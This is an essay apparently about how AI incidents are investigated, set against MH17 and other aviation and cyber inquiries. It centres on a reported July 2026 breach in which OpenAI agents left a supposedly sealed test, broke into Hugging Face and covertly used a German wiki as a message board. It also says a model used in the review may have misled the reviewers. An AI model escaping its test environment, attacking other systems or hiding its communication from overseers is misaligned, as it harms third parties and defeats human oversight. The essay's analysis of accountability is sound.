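The Dutch Safety Board followed the aviation rules. It identified the weapon as a Buk, a Russian-made missile system, and calculated the area it came from, but did not say who fired it. It also criticised Ukraine for leaving the airspace open. Russian experts took part, and the board published their objections with its replies. A separate criminal investigation by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In 2022, Dutch judges convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth, the only defendant with lawyers at the trial.

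Russia rejected all of this. Its defence ministry had first suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet was involved, and the missile's Russian manufacturer later blamed a Ukrainian Buk. Russia also used its United Nations veto to block an international tribunal. Its best argument was that Ukraine, which it considered a suspect, took part in the criminal investigation while Russia did not. This weakened the inquiry's independence, though the acquittal is evidence that the judges did not simply adopt the prosecutors' case.

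Russian opinion had formed long before any of these findings. The Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, surveyed Russians within two weeks of the crash. Roughly four in five blamed Ukrainian forces, and about 3 per cent blamed the separatists. Russian state television had promoted the view that Ukrainian forces were responsible from the start, and few Russians would later hear the investigators' evidence from a source they trusted.

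The inquiries did persuade other governments and courts. In 2025, the council of the United Nations' aviation agency and the European Court of Human Rights both found against Russia. Investigators could work without Russia's help because much of the evidence, including wreckage, photographs and intercepted calls, was outside its control. WHO's investigators had no such evidence to use instead when China blocked the second phase of their inquiry in Wuhan. An AI disaster would probably be more like the Wuhan case, since most of the useful records would be on the developer's computers.

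All these investigations took much longer than the public needs to form an opinion.

| Event | Finding | Approximate time taken |
|---|---|---|
| EgyptAir flight 990, October 1999 | NTSB report | 2 years 5 months |
| Flight MH17, July 2014 | Dutch Safety Board report | 15 months |
| Flight MH17, July 2014 | Convictions in a Dutch court | 8 years 4 months |
| Microsoft email theft, discovered in June 2023 | Cyber Safety Review Board report | 9 months |
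| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Report by Wijk and colleagues | 6 weeks |

### Who reviewed the Hugging Face breach

The review of the July 2026 breach was fast because OpenAI invited the reviewers in, but this also let OpenAI set the terms. OpenAI said its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's own investigation. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done. Neither could count as independent, because the committee is part of OpenAI and CrowdStrike was advising the company.

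Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt of METR and Redwood Research wrote the third review. Around the time of the breach, METR had published a description of a proper investigation, which The Decoder summarised in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that description with the access that Redwood Research described.

| What METR wanted | What the reviewers got |
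|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the research prototype behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete records | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and a copy of the agents' main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as the origin of the behaviour was outside the agreed scope |
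| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI's offices |

The agreement listed seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded the questions of whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how competently the company had investigated itself. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from the last week. OpenAI had planned for two days of work but invited the reviewers back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

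OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected some drafting and editing decisions. These disclosures make the report more believable, but they also confirm that the reviewers were not fully independent.

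The three reviewers had far more material than they could read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, to search and summarise it. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The reviewers checked what they could by hand but could not rule out that it had misled them. Using another company's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but few Americans find verification by any AI persuasive.

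### Whether critics accepted the result

Most prominent critics attacked the terms of the review rather than its findings. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the review to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said reviewers who hope to be invited back cannot press a company too hard. He wanted dozens of investigators with no relationship to OpenAI to have as much time as they needed.

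Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September to ask whether the company had refused the reviewers any information. He also asked when its safety committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's advice. In the same letter, he used the outside reviews' findings as evidence against OpenAI. Critics could reasonably question the reviewers' access and still cite their findings, because when OpenAI could edit a report, the parts that embarrass the company are more credible than the parts that favour it, such as the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans.

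The report's narrow scope soon became a problem. Less than two weeks after it appeared, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also used a little-read German wiki as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

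The wiki was directly relevant to whether the breach was part of a pattern, a question that Wijk and colleagues' agreement had excluded from their review. It did not contradict their findings about July, but it gave readers who had taken the report as a full account a reason to distrust it, even though the reviewers had listed the report's limits.

The companies' own accounts also differed in how much readers could check. In late July, Forlini contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's seven bullet points. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's later report ran to 37 pages but contained no code and left out the instructions the company had given the agents. Those instructions matter a great deal in judging whether the models acted without orders. The outside reviewers described them, but most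 people have to take that description on trust.

### The European inquiries

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, can investigate without being invited. Its AI Office has enforced the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The office can demand information, appoint independent experts and require access to a model, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers can be fined for that alone.

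OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the office documents voluntarily. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office had found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

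The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reported that nobody is sure how it applies when a model leaves a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that the Act can apply once a company uses a model internally, even if it never sells the model. That argument may not cover a prototype that OpenAI was only testing. The law is easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public the same month. People familiar with the Commission's plans also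 say that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks properly, whatever the status of the test.

The exemption makes sense for experiments that affect nobody else, because rules written for products would slow research for little benefit. That reasoning is much weaker when an experiment leads to a break-in at another company.

Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its findings may not convince many Americans. It can both investigate the cause and fine the company responsible up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, whereas aviation gives these jobs to separate bodies. The Next Web noted that President Trump had threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July. His supporters might see a finding against OpenAI as another attack on American business. The Commission's panel of 60 independent experts could help, but only if the panel published its reasoning under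 its own name.

### Rules on reporting incidents

An investigation cannot begin until someone reports the incident. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when. Confidential reports may help officials, but they do not persuade the public.

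American rules are narrower. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report certain critical incidents to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. The rule would cover the hypothetical power failure but not the Hugging Face breach. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that none of the American transparency laws passed so far would have covered OpenAI's incidents. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the July breach whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer.

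OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents. A company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes embarrassing, so critics want a legal duty to disclose. But a legal duty would not make a company notice what its models were doing, which OpenAI failed to do in July. Strict penalties could discourage companies from looking for misbehaviour, unless the law punished failures to monitor as well as failures to report.

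### A permanent investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. The investigator could demand documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, an investigation would need a clear trigger and could cover only the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority over others.

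This proposal would give investigators better access than any voluntary review. Its main weakness is political control. An administration can easily end an inquiry, as happened with the Cyber Safety Review Board. The NTSB itself is vulnerable too, since Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Fixed terms, members from both parties and a legal duty to publish would make interference harder, though a determined president might still succeed.

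Limiting each investigation to one incident could also repeat July's mistake of excluding the wider pattern. Air crash investigators can usually examine earlier faults in the same type of aircraft, and AI investigators would need similar freedom to examine earlier misbehaviour by the same models.

Blumenthal prefers independent audits, which his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make compulsory. Auditors could preserve records and learn how a developer works before a disaster, which would save time afterward. But an auditor who had approved the developer's precautions would have a reason to play down their failure, so someone else should investigate the disaster. Under METR's proposal, companies would track incidents, and outsiders would lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. This could start without a new law, but companies would decide how much access to give, as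 Krueger complained.

A national investigator would have the most trouble being believed if the suspects included another country. If an American agency found that a Chinese model had caused the power failure, Chinese officials would have strong reasons to dispute the finding. They would also have little reason to believe a finding that an American model had caused it without anyone's orders. Aviation investigators admit the other country's experts and publish their dissent, which would at least let outsiders compare the arguments. But the developer would have to let foreign experts examine its most valuable secrets, and its own government might forbid that.
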